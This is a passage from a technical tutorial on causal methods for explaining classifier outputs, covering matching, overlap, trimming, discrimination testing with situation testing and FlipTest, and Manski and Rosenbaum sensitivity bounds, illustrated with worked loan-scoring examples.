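
A larger candidate set usually contains closer matches, but all the outputs being compared should come from the same version of the classifier. If the vendor updated the classifier in March, comparing a February applicant without a degree to an April applicant with one mixes the effect of the degree with the effect of the update.

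The analyst must also decide whether one candidate can serve as a match several times. In the loan table, reuse lets the ten applicants with a job and no degree serve all 40 degree holders with jobs. Abadie and Imbens show that the estimate is then a weighted comparison in which each instance has the weight

1 + K/M

where K is the number of times it serves as a match. If the 40 degree holders share the ten matches evenly, each of the ten serves four times and has a weight of 5. In the other direction, ten applicants share 40 possible matches, so each of the 40 serves a quarter of a time on average and has a weight of 1.25. These are exactly the weights that inverse probability weighting gave.

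Reusing an instance in several matches makes the matches closer but usually makes the estimate noisier, because random variation in that instance's outcome counts several times. This matters little when the classifier is deterministic and the log contains all its inputs. Reuse also lets the analyst match every instance, so the estimate applies to the whole population.

Setting a maximum distance excludes the worst matches. With a limit of one year, the discrepancy in the example cannot exceed 0.02. In general, if the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the discrepancy is at most L times the limit. However, some instances may go unmatched, as with a caliper on the propensity score.

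Many classifiers do not change so smoothly. The output of a decision tree jumps wherever the tree splits, and a yes-or-no decision jumps at its threshold. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.51 or more. Our applicant would score 0.50 with a degree and 0.40 without one, so the bank would refuse her either way and the direct effect on approval is zero. But a graduate with one more year in her job scores 0.52 and gets the loan. Matching the two gives an estimated effect of 1. When scores are available, it is therefore safer to use them as the output in step 3 than to use decisions alone.

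### How many matches to average

Using several matches can reduce the error because some of their discrepancies cancel. Suppose the five nearest graduates to our applicant have 8, 1, 10, 15 and 20 years in their jobs. (The classifier is the one with the 0.02 per year, and the housing question plays no part.)

| Matches used | Years of the last one added | Average discrepancy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
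| 1 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

One of the first two graduates has fewer years in the job than the applicant and the other has more, so their discrepancies nearly cancel. The later graduates all have more. Someone with 5 years in her job can be matched to a graduate with 25 years more, but not to one with more than 5 years fewer. As the number of matches grows, the estimate moves towards a comparison with the average graduate, which is the raw comparison that matching was supposed to replace.

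Averaging also reduces random variation in the outcomes. Abadie and Imbens (2004), in *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, show how quickly this benefit runs out. With one continuous covariate and a large sample, the variance of a matching estimate exceeds the lowest achievable variance by less than

1 / (2M)

or 50% with one match and 10% with five. In their simulations of the job-training data, the adjusted estimates had the smallest errors with 4 or 16 matches.

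### Why matches get worse as covariates multiply

Each additional covariate is another way for two instances to differ. Suppose a log has 10,000 candidates whose k covariates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cube that contains one candidate on average has a volume of 1/10,000, so each side has length 10,000^(−1/k).

| Covariates | Length of each side |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.16 |
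| 10 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.83 |

With ten covariates, the cube spans 40% of each covariate's range. Halving its sides would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many candidates.

Abadie and Imbens prove that the error from inexact matches can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/k), where N is the number of instances and k the number of continuous covariates. Chance variation shrinks as N^(−1/2), so the matching error becomes negligible by comparison with one covariate, but can shrink at the same rate with two. With three or more, the matching error can come to dominate, and an ordinary confidence interval, which accounts only for chance variation, may then be shifted away from the true effect. Categorical covariates don't affect these rates because exact matches on them become available as N grows, but in a small log they also cause error from inexact matches.

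Randomising the treatment feature does not improve the rate either. Even if a coin toss decided who got a degree, an applicant's nearest match would still have somewhat different covariates. A simple comparison of averages would be unbiased in such an experiment, so matching can introduce bias.

Matching error is a smaller problem if the analyst wants only the effect among instances that have the feature, and there are many candidates without it. The error becomes negligible in large samples if the number of candidates grows faster than the number of instances to match raised to the power k/2, where k is the number of covariates. With four covariates, that means faster than the square of the number of instances. As a very rough guide, 100 instances would need well over 10,000 candidates.

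For a deterministic classifier with a complete log, inexact matching is usually the main concern even with few covariates, because the outputs have no random variation. The remedies are to leave out inputs that the classifier is known to ignore, adjust by regression, or compress the covariates. Clivio and colleagues argue that Mahalanobis distance performs poorly in high dimensions because it treats all interactions between covariates as equally important. Their compression method, like the propensity score, may lose information that affects the classifier's output.

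### Matching texts

A text has no short list of covariates, so the matches depend almost entirely on how the analyst measures similarity. Gat and colleagues work with restaurant reviews labeled for food, service, ambiance and noise. To estimate how changing the service from negative to positive affects a classifier's predicted rating, they match reviews with negative service to similar reviews with positive service.

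One approach matches on predicted concept values. A small language model predicts the values of the other three concepts, and the analyst picks at random from the candidates that match the original on all three. This targets the confounders directly. However, it treats faint praise for the food the same as a rave, ignores style and length, and depends on correct predictions. There may also be no candidate that matches on all three concepts.

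Another approach uses a general *embedding*, a list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. Gat and colleagues measure the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

s(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

where φ(x) is the embedding of x. A general embedding reflects wording and style and always yields a nearest candidate, but it gives no special weight to the confounders. A review that praises the lobster and the decor may be closest to one that praises the lobster and complains about the decor.

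An embedding trained to predict star ratings has a different weakness. Better service tends to raise a rating, so a good match for a review with bad service will often have a higher rating, and this embedding would tend to place the two far apart.

### An embedding trained to find counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues instead train an embedding for the concept under study. For each training review, they assemble four sets of texts. Their example is the review with the rude waiter:

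| Set | Example | How it relates to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." | Good food and ambiance, bad service |
| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | Only the service has changed |
| Matched samples | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | A different review with good service and the same values for the other concepts |
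| Misspecified counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | The wrong concept has changed: the decor is gone and the service is still bad |
| Misspecified matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | A different review with different values for the other concepts |

ChatGPT writes up to ten counterfactuals for each review, as well as the misspecified counterfactuals. The other two sets consist of real reviews, which a smaller model sorts by predicting their concepts. These predictions are also used to discard counterfactuals in which ChatGPT changed another concept by mistake.

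Training uses a *contrastive loss*, a penalty that is small when the original is more similar to the texts in one set, X₊, than to those in another, X₋:

L = −log [ Σ₊ exp(s(x, x₊)/c) / (Σ₊ exp(s(x, x₊)/c) + Σ₋ exp(s(x, x₋)/c)) ]

The sums run over the texts in the two sets, and c is a constant that controls how heavily the loss penalises small differences in similarity. Suppose c is 0.1 and each set has one text. If the similarity is 0.8 to the text in X₊ and 0.6 to the one in X₋, the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the embedding to reduce the loss, which pulls the text in X₊ closer and pushes the one in X₋ away.

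The loss is meant to teach this ranking, from most to least similar to the original:

counterfactuals > matched samples > misspecified counterfactuals > misspecified matches

Four sets form six pairs, and the total loss has a term for each pair. A counterfactual ranks first because it keeps the original's style, details and other concepts. A matched sample ranks second and is usually the best option found in a collection of real reviews. Misspecified counterfactuals rank above misspecified matches because they still share the original's style.

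If the service labels are correct, "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" cannot be chosen as a match, because its service is still negative. It is used in training to keep the embedding from relying on shared words. When Gat and colleagues left out either the matched samples or the misspecified counterfactuals, the embedding ranked texts like this above valid matches.

After training, finding a match requires only comparing embeddings, not generating new text with a language model. But the match for the lobster review may still be the pizza review. The estimated effect of better service then also includes the classifier's response to pizza instead of lobster and to a cosy room instead of excellent decor. This is match discrepancy again, and it is harder to correct here because the exact counterfactual is unknown. The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on whether the candidate set contains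 a close match.

Averaging over several matches removes some of this variation, since one match may be more enthusiastic about the food than the original review and another less. With the trained embedding, the error in explaining one rating classifier fell until about 20 matches and then rose, and after 100 it was back to the level of a single match. These figures come from candidate sets of more than 250 reviews. Each further match is less like the original, so a smaller set would probably call for fewer matches.

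### Testing for discrimination

*Situation testing* is a legal method of looking for discrimination by comparing how similar people fare when they differ in a protected attribute such as gender. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini turned it into a nearest-neighbour search through past decisions. When a woman complains about being refused a loan, the analyst finds the k women and the k men most similar to her and computes

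Δp = p_w − p_m

where p_w and p_m are the shares of these women and men whom the bank refused. Using a group of women instead of the complainant alone guards against mistaking an unusual decision for a pattern.

Alvarez and Ruggieri add a one-sided confidence interval with the lower limit

Δp − z √[(p_w(1 − p_w) + p_m(1 − p_m)) / k]

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. Suppose the bank refused 9 of the 15 nearest women and 4 of the 15 nearest men. Then Δp is 0.33 and the lower limit is 0.05, so the difference is statistically significant. Alvarez and Ruggieri call such a result potential discrimination, which still has to be argued in court.

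If a classifier decides only by salary and account balance, a man and a woman with the same figures get the same decision. Any difference that ordinary situation testing finds must then come from match discrepancy. For example, the nearest men may earn slightly more than the nearest women, with the bank's threshold lying between them.

In Alvarez and Ruggieri's example of *counterfactual situation testing*, the bank refuses a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. They use a causal model of how gender affects both figures to calculate what hers would have been if she were a man. They work out which part of each figure the model does not attribute to gender, then change her gender and recalculate the figures with that part unchanged. This gives a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The k women are still those nearest to her actual figures, but the k men are now those nearest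 to the recalculated ones.

The comparison therefore includes the effect of gender on income, so its result is closer to a total effect. On both synthetic and real data, this version found more cases of potential discrimination than ordinary situation testing. It found such cases even when the classifier gave each complainant the same decision as her counterfactual, because people near a threshold can have neighbours on both sides of it.

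The test's accuracy depends on the causal model, so more cases do not mean greater accuracy. If the model assigns higher salaries to men, the test will, by design, compare the complainant with richer men, whom the bank approves more often. Alvarez and Ruggieri say this model has no ground truth and describe it as an agreed view of the problem, to which experts and other stakeholders can contribute.

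*FlipTest* (2019) uses no causal model. It pairs the groups as a whole by *optimal transport*, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance between paired members, under a chosen measure of distance. Suppose three women earn 30,000, 35,000 and 40,000, three men earn 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000, and the bank approves salaries of 45,000 or more. Nearest-neighbour matching with reuse pairs all three women with the man who earns 40,000, and the bank refuses all four. If the measure is the squared difference in salary, optimal transport pairs the lowest-paid woman with the lowest-paid man, the middle with the middle and the highest with the highest. In two of these three pairs, the bank refuses the woman and approves the man.

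These pairs can reveal whom the bank's rule disadvantages, and *FlipTest* reports finding examples that earlier tests missed in data on policing and hiring. But the difference within a pair is a causal effect of gender only if the man's salary is what the woman would have earned as a man. Optimal transport does not establish this, because it would produce the same pairs if the men earned more only because they were older.

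## Checking that comparable instances exist

Matching and weighting give meaningful estimates only under overlap, the condition that the propensity score satisfies 0 < e(x) < 1 at every combination of covariate values x. Both can produce an estimate when overlap fails, because nearest-neighbour matching finds a partner for every instance, however distant, and weighting can be applied to almost any log.

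### Two classifiers with the same log

Suppose the log holds 50 applicants with both a degree and a stable job and 50 with neither. Two different classifiers could have produced it:

A: score = 0.2 + 0.1·D + 0.5·J

B: score = 0.2 + 0.5·D + 0.1·J

| Degree | Stable job | Applicants | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
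| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Classifiers A and B give the same score to every applicant in the log, but the direct effect of a degree is 0.1 in A and 0.5 in B. No method can tell them apart using only the log, even with a million more applicants of the same two kinds. If we assume only that scores lie between 0 and 1, the average direct effect could be anything from −0.2 to 0.8.

The usual methods still return estimates, but none of them matches the effect in A or B. Every applicant has a weight of 1, so weighting returns the raw gap of 0.60. Nearest-neighbour matching with no maximum distance also returns 0.60, because the only available partners differ in employment too. A linear regression has infinitely many equally good solutions, so the result depends on a convention in the software. The software attributes 0.60 to the degree if it drops the job column, nothing if it drops the degree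 column, and about 0.30 if it slightly penalises large coefficients.

With query access, the analyst can take an applicant who has both a job and a degree, change D to 0 and run the classifier, which returns 0.7 if it is A and 0.3 if it is B. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes a "philosophic difficulty" in thinking about counterfactual outcomes for people whose propensity is exactly 0 or 1. The difficulty is smaller for a program, which has a definite output for any valid input. But A and B differ only on applications that the bank has never received, so an auditor interested in its past applicants could ignore the difference. A developer would have to consider it, because the bank may start to attract people with a job and no degree.

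A combination can also be missing by chance. If 1% of all applicants have a stable job and no degree, 37% of random samples of 100 will include none of them. More data would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help if the combination were missing because employers require a degree for every stable job.

### The Parkinson's experiment

Khademi and Honavar applied their six weighting methods to a neural network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 voice measures. The data, which UCI's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009) describes, come from 5,875 recordings of 42 people. Two of the measures, Jitter:RAP and Jitter:DDP, reflect how much the length of the voice's vibrations varies from one cycle to the next. These are their estimated effects on the predicted severity:

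| Weighting method | Jitter:RAP | p | Jitter:DDP | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate-balancing score | −2,714 | < 0.01 | 2,536 | 0.01 |
| Non-parametric version of it | 23,826 | < 0.01 | 2,307 | 0.49 |
| Boosted models | −3,561 | 0.21 | 3,591 | 0.20 |
| Optimised weights | 3,055 | 0.38 | −3,029 | 0.38 |
| Linear model | −4,776 | < 0.01 | 4,851 | < 0.01 |
| Combination of several models | −4,804 | < 0.01 | 4,880 | < 0.01 |

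The first two estimates for Jitter:RAP have opposite signs, and both are highly significant. The definitions of the two measures explain how this can happen. Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the lengths of three consecutive cycles. RAP compares the middle one with the average of all three:

|T₂ − (T₁ + T₂ + T₃)/3| = |2T₂ − T₁ − T₃| / 3

DDP compares the change from the second cycle to the third with the change from the first to the second:

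|(T₃ − T₂) − (T₂ − T₁)| = |2T₂ − T₁ − T₃|

Both measures average these quantities over a recording and divide by the average cycle length, so DDP is always three times RAP. The manual for Praat, a program for analysing speech, defines both measures on the page *Voice 2. Jitter*. Its *PointProcess* page gives the full formula for DDP and describes the ratio as exact. UCI lists both columns only as measures of variation in frequency, but their names match Praat's.

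Holding DDP fixed therefore also fixes RAP. Overlap fails for every recording, and the data contain no information about the effect of RAP alone. The software probably returned finite estimates only because the values in the file are rounded, so the ratio is not always exactly three. In five of the six rows, the two estimates nearly cancel. We would expect this if the network received the two columns on a common scale, because the columns would then be nearly identical and the data would determine only the sum of their effects.

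Khademi and Honavar list overlap among their assumptions, but for continuous features they require only that the density of the treatment feature be "non-negative", which is true of every density. Overlap requires the density to be positive. The p-values would not reveal a lack of overlap either, because they reflect how much an estimate would vary between samples, and every sample would lack the same comparison.

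### When estimators agree

Khademi and Honavar advise trusting effects on which the estimators largely agree, but estimators can agree and still be wrong. The conflicting signs for Jitter:RAP are a good reason to distrust its estimated effect. Yet the last two methods agree on that effect to within 1%, both with p below 0.01, even though the data cannot identify it. The combination of models may have relied heavily on a linear model much like the one in the row above, in which case both estimates come from the same extrapolation. If Khademi and Honavar had run only these two methods and the covariate-balancing score, they would have had three significant negative estimates and no conflicting signs to warn them. In the log with two kinds of applicant, weighting and nearest-neighbour matching give the same wrong estimate, 0.60.

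Agreement between methods is better evidence when the data contain comparable instances. All six methods estimate the effect of age at between 15.2 and 16.8. This estimate is more believable because no other column is a multiple of age, but comparisons between ages involve only 42 people, regardless of how many recordings each person made.

If Khademi and Honavar had changed RAP alone and run the network again, they would have measured its response to a voice that cannot exist, because DDP is always three times RAP. Changing both while keeping that ratio would have come closer to measuring how the network responds to an irregular voice, though other measures of jitter would probably have to change as well.

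### Why more inputs make overlap harder

Analysts usually add covariates to reduce the risk of hidden confounding. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that adding covariates also makes overlap less likely, because a more detailed description of a person predicts the treatment feature better.

Suppose half of all applicants have a degree and the form has many independent yes-or-no questions. On each one, 60% of degree holders answer yes, compared with 40% of the others. Each yes then multiplies the odds of a degree by 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. A degree holder who answers yes to exactly 60% of the questions has these propensity scores:

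| Questions | Yes | No | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.9997 |

A hundred covariates together can nearly determine the value of the feature being studied, even if each reveals little about it alone, so few instances match on the covariates but differ in that feature. An analyst estimating a direct effect can't avoid this problem by using fewer covariates, because they must include every other input to which the classifier responds.

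Many methods need *strict overlap*, which keeps the propensity score at least some distance η from both ends:

η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η

D'Amour and colleagues prove that this limits how much the two groups can differ. If half of the instances have the treatment feature, the average gap between the groups' means, taken over p covariates, is at most

√(1/[η(1 − η)] − 4) / √p

standard deviations when the covariates are independent. For η = 0.1, that is 0.27 with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000. In the example with the yes-or-no questions, the gap is 0.41 on every question. The limit is looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, because many columns may then carry little more information than a few.

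Strict overlap matters because of random variation in the outcomes. For methods that assume nothing about the form of the effect, the variance of the estimate times the number of instances cannot fall in large samples below

E[ var(Y(1) | X) / e(X) + var(Y(0) | X) / (1 − e(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)² ]

where τ(X) is the average effect at covariates X and τ is the overall average. The first two terms can become enormous when e(X) is near 0 or 1. For a deterministic classifier with all its inputs in the log, however, both variances are zero. A single graduate without a job would reveal the score of every such graduate. So when the covariates are categories, the analyst needs only one example of each combination. When they are numbers, exact twins are rare, and a shortage of comparable instances leads to match discrepancy instead.

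### Texts that state the concept

Text is an extreme case. Anyone who reads a restaurant review that calls the waiter rude knows that the service was bad. If the whole text is the covariate, the propensity for negative service is therefore practically 1 for that review and practically 0 for one that praises the waiter.

D'Amour and colleagues prove two results that show how serious this is. Under strict overlap, no model can predict the treatment feature from the covariates with an accuracy above 1 − η. And if the analyst keeps only instances with propensity scores between η and 1 − η, the share that remains is at most

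(1 − accuracy) / η

Suppose a language model can tell good service from bad in 98% of reviews. Keeping only reviews with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would then leave at most 0.02 / 0.1 = 20% of them. Most of these would hardly mention the service or be ambiguous about it, making them the least suitable for learning how a classifier responds to clear praise or complaint.

The analyst must therefore decide which parts of a text to treat as covariates. Matching only on food, ambiance and noise makes overlap likely, since good and bad service can each occur with any combination of the three. But the classifier's output can also depend on the review's style, length and other content, so hidden confounding becomes possible again. Deleting the sentence about the waiter and matching on the rest of the text is a compromise, but it may not work if another sentence mentions a complaint to the manager.

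### How to look for the problem

Four simple checks are a histogram of propensity scores for each group, the distance from each instance to its match, the share of instances left unmatched, and the *effective sample size*. The last is a measure of how far unequal weights reduce the information in a group:

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight of instance i. It equals the number of instances when all the weights are the same. The table applies these checks to three logs of 100 applicants, each with 50 degree holders. In the first, 10 people have only a degree and 10 have only a job. In the second, there is one person of each kind, and in the third there is none.

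| Check | 10 of each | 1 of each | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity scores | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0 and 1 |
| Degree holders with an exact match, partners reused | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Degree holders with an exact match, partners used once | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Effective number of degree holders after weighting | 32 | 4 | 50 |

The effective sample size is a useful warning sign in the second log, where the only graduate without a job has half of her group's total weight. In the third log it looks perfect, because there are no graduates without jobs to receive a large weight. It is useful only alongside a check that the weighted groups are balanced, and in the third log they are not.

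A histogram of estimated propensity scores can be misleading if the propensity model is wrong. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 25 for each combination of graduate parents and a stable job, and the degree holders are those with exactly one of the two. The true propensities are all 0 or 1, and no degree holder has an exact match. But a logistic regression without an interaction term gives everyone a score of 0.5, so the histogram shows perfect overlap. Each covariate on its own is also perfectly balanced. Measuring the distances to the matches would reveal the problem, as would training a decision tree to predict who has a degree, since it could do so without error. The analyst should test any such model on instances it was not trained on, because a flexible model can memorise the treatment feature even when overlap is good.

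*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a more lenient check that King and Zeng proposed. An instance passes if the analyst can estimate its missing outcome by interpolating between candidates instead of extrapolating beyond them. If every graduate has spent at least 8 years in her job, an applicant with 5 years fails. With several covariates, the instance has to lie inside the *convex hull* of the candidates, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Even this check is hard to pass with more than a few covariates. An instance that passes may still have no close match, so the estimate can be wrong if the classifier's output jumps between the candidates.

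### Trimming changes the population

The most common remedy is *trimming*, which means discarding instances that have no counterpart. Suppose the log holds 40 applicants with a degree and a job, 10 with only a job and 50 with neither. The analyst discards the 50 applicants without a job because none of them can be matched to someone who has a degree but no job. Under the bank's actual rule, the resulting estimate is 0.10, which is also correct for the people left out. Under the alternative rule 0.2 + 0.5·J + 0.2·D·J, the estimate is 0.20, while the average effect over all 100 applicants is 0.10. The analyst cannot tell from the log whether the effect among applicants with a job also holds for those without one.

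The analyst can sometimes avoid trimming by choosing a different population. To estimate the effect among instances with the treatment feature, each of them needs a comparable instance without it, but instances without the feature don't all need a match with it. In this log, all 40 degree holders have jobs, so the 10 applicants with only a job can serve as their matches. The analyst can estimate the effect for every degree holder, though not for every applicant without a degree.

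After trimming, the analyst should describe who is left. Ghosh, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Population-level and individual-level explainers for propensity score matching in observational studies*, did this for 4,042 patients over 70 with head and neck cancer, some treated with radiation alone and some also with chemotherapy. Depending on the propensity model, 431 to 650 patients had no match, and their average age was 82 to 84, compared with 77 for the matched patients. Decision trees trained to predict which patients would be matched made their first split at an age of 80 or above. Patients younger than the split had at least a 90% chance of a match, compared with 47% to 65% for the older group. A doctor who applied the result to a patient of 88 would mostly be relying on data from younger people.

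The excluded group also depends on which treatments the analyst compares. Ghosh and colleagues used a second dataset, of people with a brain cancer. When they compared chemotherapy with radiation, patients over 75 were less likely than younger ones to have a match. But when they compared radiation with the two treatments combined, patients over 80 were more likely than younger ones to have a match. The same could happen with a classifier's log if the treatment feature has several values, such as types of degree. Two estimated effects may then differ because they describe different applicants.

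### Other remedies change the question

Coarser covariates, such as five-year bands for time in a job, keep more instances but introduce some match discrepancy. Leaving out a covariate altogether can keep even more. In the log with only two kinds of applicant, dropping the job column gives everyone a propensity of 0.5, so overlap is perfect. But the resulting estimate of 0.60 is the overall difference between people with degrees and people without, including whatever comes with a degree, rather than the direct effect.

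Dropping a covariate is harmless if the classifier ignores it. Suppose the form asks about membership of an alumni association that only graduates can join. No member can then be matched to an applicant without a degree who is also a member, but if the bank's formula does not use membership, the analyst can match on the job alone. When trimming would discard most of the data, D'Amour and colleagues recommend looking for changes to the covariates like this one, which remove information about the treatment feature without creating hidden confounding. If some graduates are not members, the analyst can help justify the choice by checking in the log whether their scores differ from those of otherwise similar members.

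The analyst can treat features that always move together as one feature. In the log with two kinds of applicant, a degree and a job together add 0.60 to the score under both A and B, so the analyst can identify their joint effect from the log. RAP and DDP can likewise be treated as a single measure of jitter. The analyst then can't tell how the effect divides between the grouped features. This doesn't matter to someone with an irregular voice, because no recording could change one measure without the other. But a developer who wants to delete one of the two columns needs to know which one the network uses, and has to run the network to find out.

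## Dealing with hidden confounders

Even when every degree holder has a close match, the comparison can mislead if the matched applicants differ in something missing from the log. Such a difference cannot bias an estimate of the direct effect if the classifier is deterministic and the log contains all its inputs, because the analyst then holds every input except the treatment feature fixed.

Hidden confounders return in four situations:

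| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The log omits an input | The bank's records leave out the job column |
| The treatment feature is a concept | Critical customers complain more about service and also write in a harsher style |
| The list of concepts is incomplete | Noisy restaurants tend to have bad service, and nobody labeled the noise |
| The analyst wants a total effect | Family wealth helps people get both degrees and jobs |

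Query access solves the first problem. If the bank's program looks up each applicant's job itself, the analyst can run it on the same applicant with two values of D without learning the job. The last problem remains, because running the program doesn't show how people come to have degrees.

Query access helps with hidden confounders of a concept if the analyst can edit that concept and leave the rest of the input unchanged. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* describes a case from 2020 in which Google's image-labelling service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person. The two pictures could also have differed in lighting, angle or background. But when users recoloured the dark hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". Comparing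 the original picture with the recoloured one removes most of the hidden differences, although the edit was crude and may have altered more than skin colour.

### How wrong could the estimate be?

Suppose the bank's log contains only the degree and the score, and applicants got their jobs before their degrees. The true effect is 0.10, but the analyst sees only the raw gap of 0.40.

To find out what the log establishes by itself, we can split up the average score that all 100 applicants would have with a degree. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out this method, which Manski introduced in 1990:

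E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1) | D = 1]·P(D = 1) + E[Y(1) | D = 0]·P(D = 0)

The log supplies everything except E[Y(1) | D = 0], the average score that the 50 applicants without a degree would get if they had one. If we know only that scores lie between 0 and 1, this average could be anything from 0 to 1. The same goes for the average score that graduates would get without their degrees. So the possible averages for all 100 applicants are

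with a degree: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.35 to 0.85

without a degree: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (0 to 1) = 0.15 to 0.65

The smallest possible effect is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, and the largest is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. (The range of −0.2 to 0.8 for the log with only two kinds of applicant comes from the same calculation.)

For outputs between 0 and 1, this range is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero, so it can never show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. It is still half as wide as the range without any data, which is −1 to 1. A larger log would not narrow it, because the log would still lack the missing averages. Knowing tighter limits on the scores would narrow it. If the bank's program could only produce scores from 0.2 to 0.8, the effect would have to be between −0.10 and 0.50.

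### Limiting the strength of the confounder

The estimated effect is 0.40 if we assume there are no hidden confounders, but it could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.70 if we assume nothing about them. A *sensitivity analysis* makes an intermediate assumption, that hidden confounders have at most a certain strength, and works out which effects are possible under it.

One version is Tan's *marginal sensitivity model*. As *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) defines it, learning the hidden variable can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ among people with the same recorded covariates. In the loan log, the overall odds of having a degree are 50 to 50, or 1. They are 40 to 10, or 4, among applicants with a stable job and 10 to 40, or ¼, among the others. Having a stable job, the hidden variable here, therefore has a strength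 of Λ = 4.

Limiting the odds also limits the weights in inverse probability weighting. If the overall odds are 1, each applicant's correct weight lies between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ. The analyst doesn't know the correct weights, but can search this range for the ones that make the estimated effect as small or as large as possible. The weights in each group must average 2, so that 50 people represent 100.

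With Λ = 4, the weights run from 1.25 to 5. The smallest effect comes from giving a weight of 5 to the ten graduates who score 0.3 and the ten other applicants who score 0.7, and 1.25 to everyone else. These are the weights an analyst with the job column would use, so the result is 0.10.

| Λ | Possible average effects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.10 to 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.04 to 0.49 |

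An analyst could report that the effect is at least 0.30 unless some hidden variable more than doubles or halves the odds of a degree. Readers can judge whether such a variable is likely, using the recorded covariates as a rough guide. If none of these changes the odds by more than a factor of 1.5, a hidden variable with Λ = 4 would be unusually strong. The same table applies to the total effect when the hidden variable is family wealth.

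The lower limit in the table never reaches zero, however large Λ gets, because any finite Λ implies that every kind of applicant sometimes has a degree and sometimes doesn't. The missing scores must therefore be among those already seen in the other group. This assumption can fail badly. One example is the log in which 50 applicants have a degree and a job and 50 have neither, with the job column deleted. All graduates score 0.8 and all the others 0.2, so every choice of weights gives an effect of exactly 0.60. But if the program is the one that adds 0.1 for a degree and 0.5 for a job, the true effect is 0.10. No finite Λ allows for this, because the job completely determines who has a degree in this log.

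Λ also limits the worst case, so a few applicants with extreme odds can force the analyst to choose a large value. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) limits the average strength of confounding instead. Analysts can also narrow the range by using an *instrument*, a variable that influences the treatment feature but has no other connection to the outcome. A lottery for university scholarships would be an example. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) combines instruments with limits on hidden confounding and applies this approach to the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment to study how Medicaid coverage affects emergency department visits.

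### Rosenbaum bounds for matched pairs

Rosenbaum proposed a sensitivity analysis for matched data in 1987. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) reviews a form of it in which two people in the same matched set may differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. For the hidden job, Γ is 4 / ¼ = 16. Γ is larger than Λ because it compares two applicants with each other, while Λ compares each of them with the overall odds.

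The analyst then asks whether confounding of that strength could have produced the result if the treatment feature had no effect on anyone. The loan log has no covariates left to match on, so suppose the analyst pairs the 50 graduates with the 50 other applicants at random. In a typical pairing, the graduate has the higher score in all but two of the 50 pairs, and in those two only the other applicant has a job.

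If a degree made no difference and there were no hidden confounding, the higher scorer in each pair would be the graduate with probability ½. With hidden confounding, this probability could be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ). The largest possible p-value is the chance of getting at least 48 out of 50 at that probability:

| Γ | Largest p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻¹² |
| 4 | 0.001 |
| 7 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.43 |

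To explain the result away at the 5% level, a hidden confounder would have to make one applicant's odds of a degree more than seven times another's. An applicant's job changes those odds by more than that. A large threshold makes hidden confounding a less plausible explanation but does not rule it out. The test also does not estimate the size of the effect. It addresses only whether the effect is zero for everybody, which is the hypothesis *A First Course in Causal Inference* considers the method best suited to.

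Match discrepancy also causes bias. *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) calls this *overt bias*, as distinct from the *hidden bias* due to unmeasured confounders. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies with Flexible Matched Designs* (2024), Rosenbaum's procedure is still usable when there is match discrepancy, but the measure of bias then depends on both match quality and hidden confounding. An analyst with poor matches should therefore consider larger values of Γ.

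A single limit on hidden bias for all pairs can be too pessimistic if a few pairs have exceptionally large biases, for instance because some employers require and pay for a degree. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) lets the analyst assume a limit on the bias in, say, 90% of the matched sets and leave the rest unrestricted.

### Looking for hidden confounding in the data

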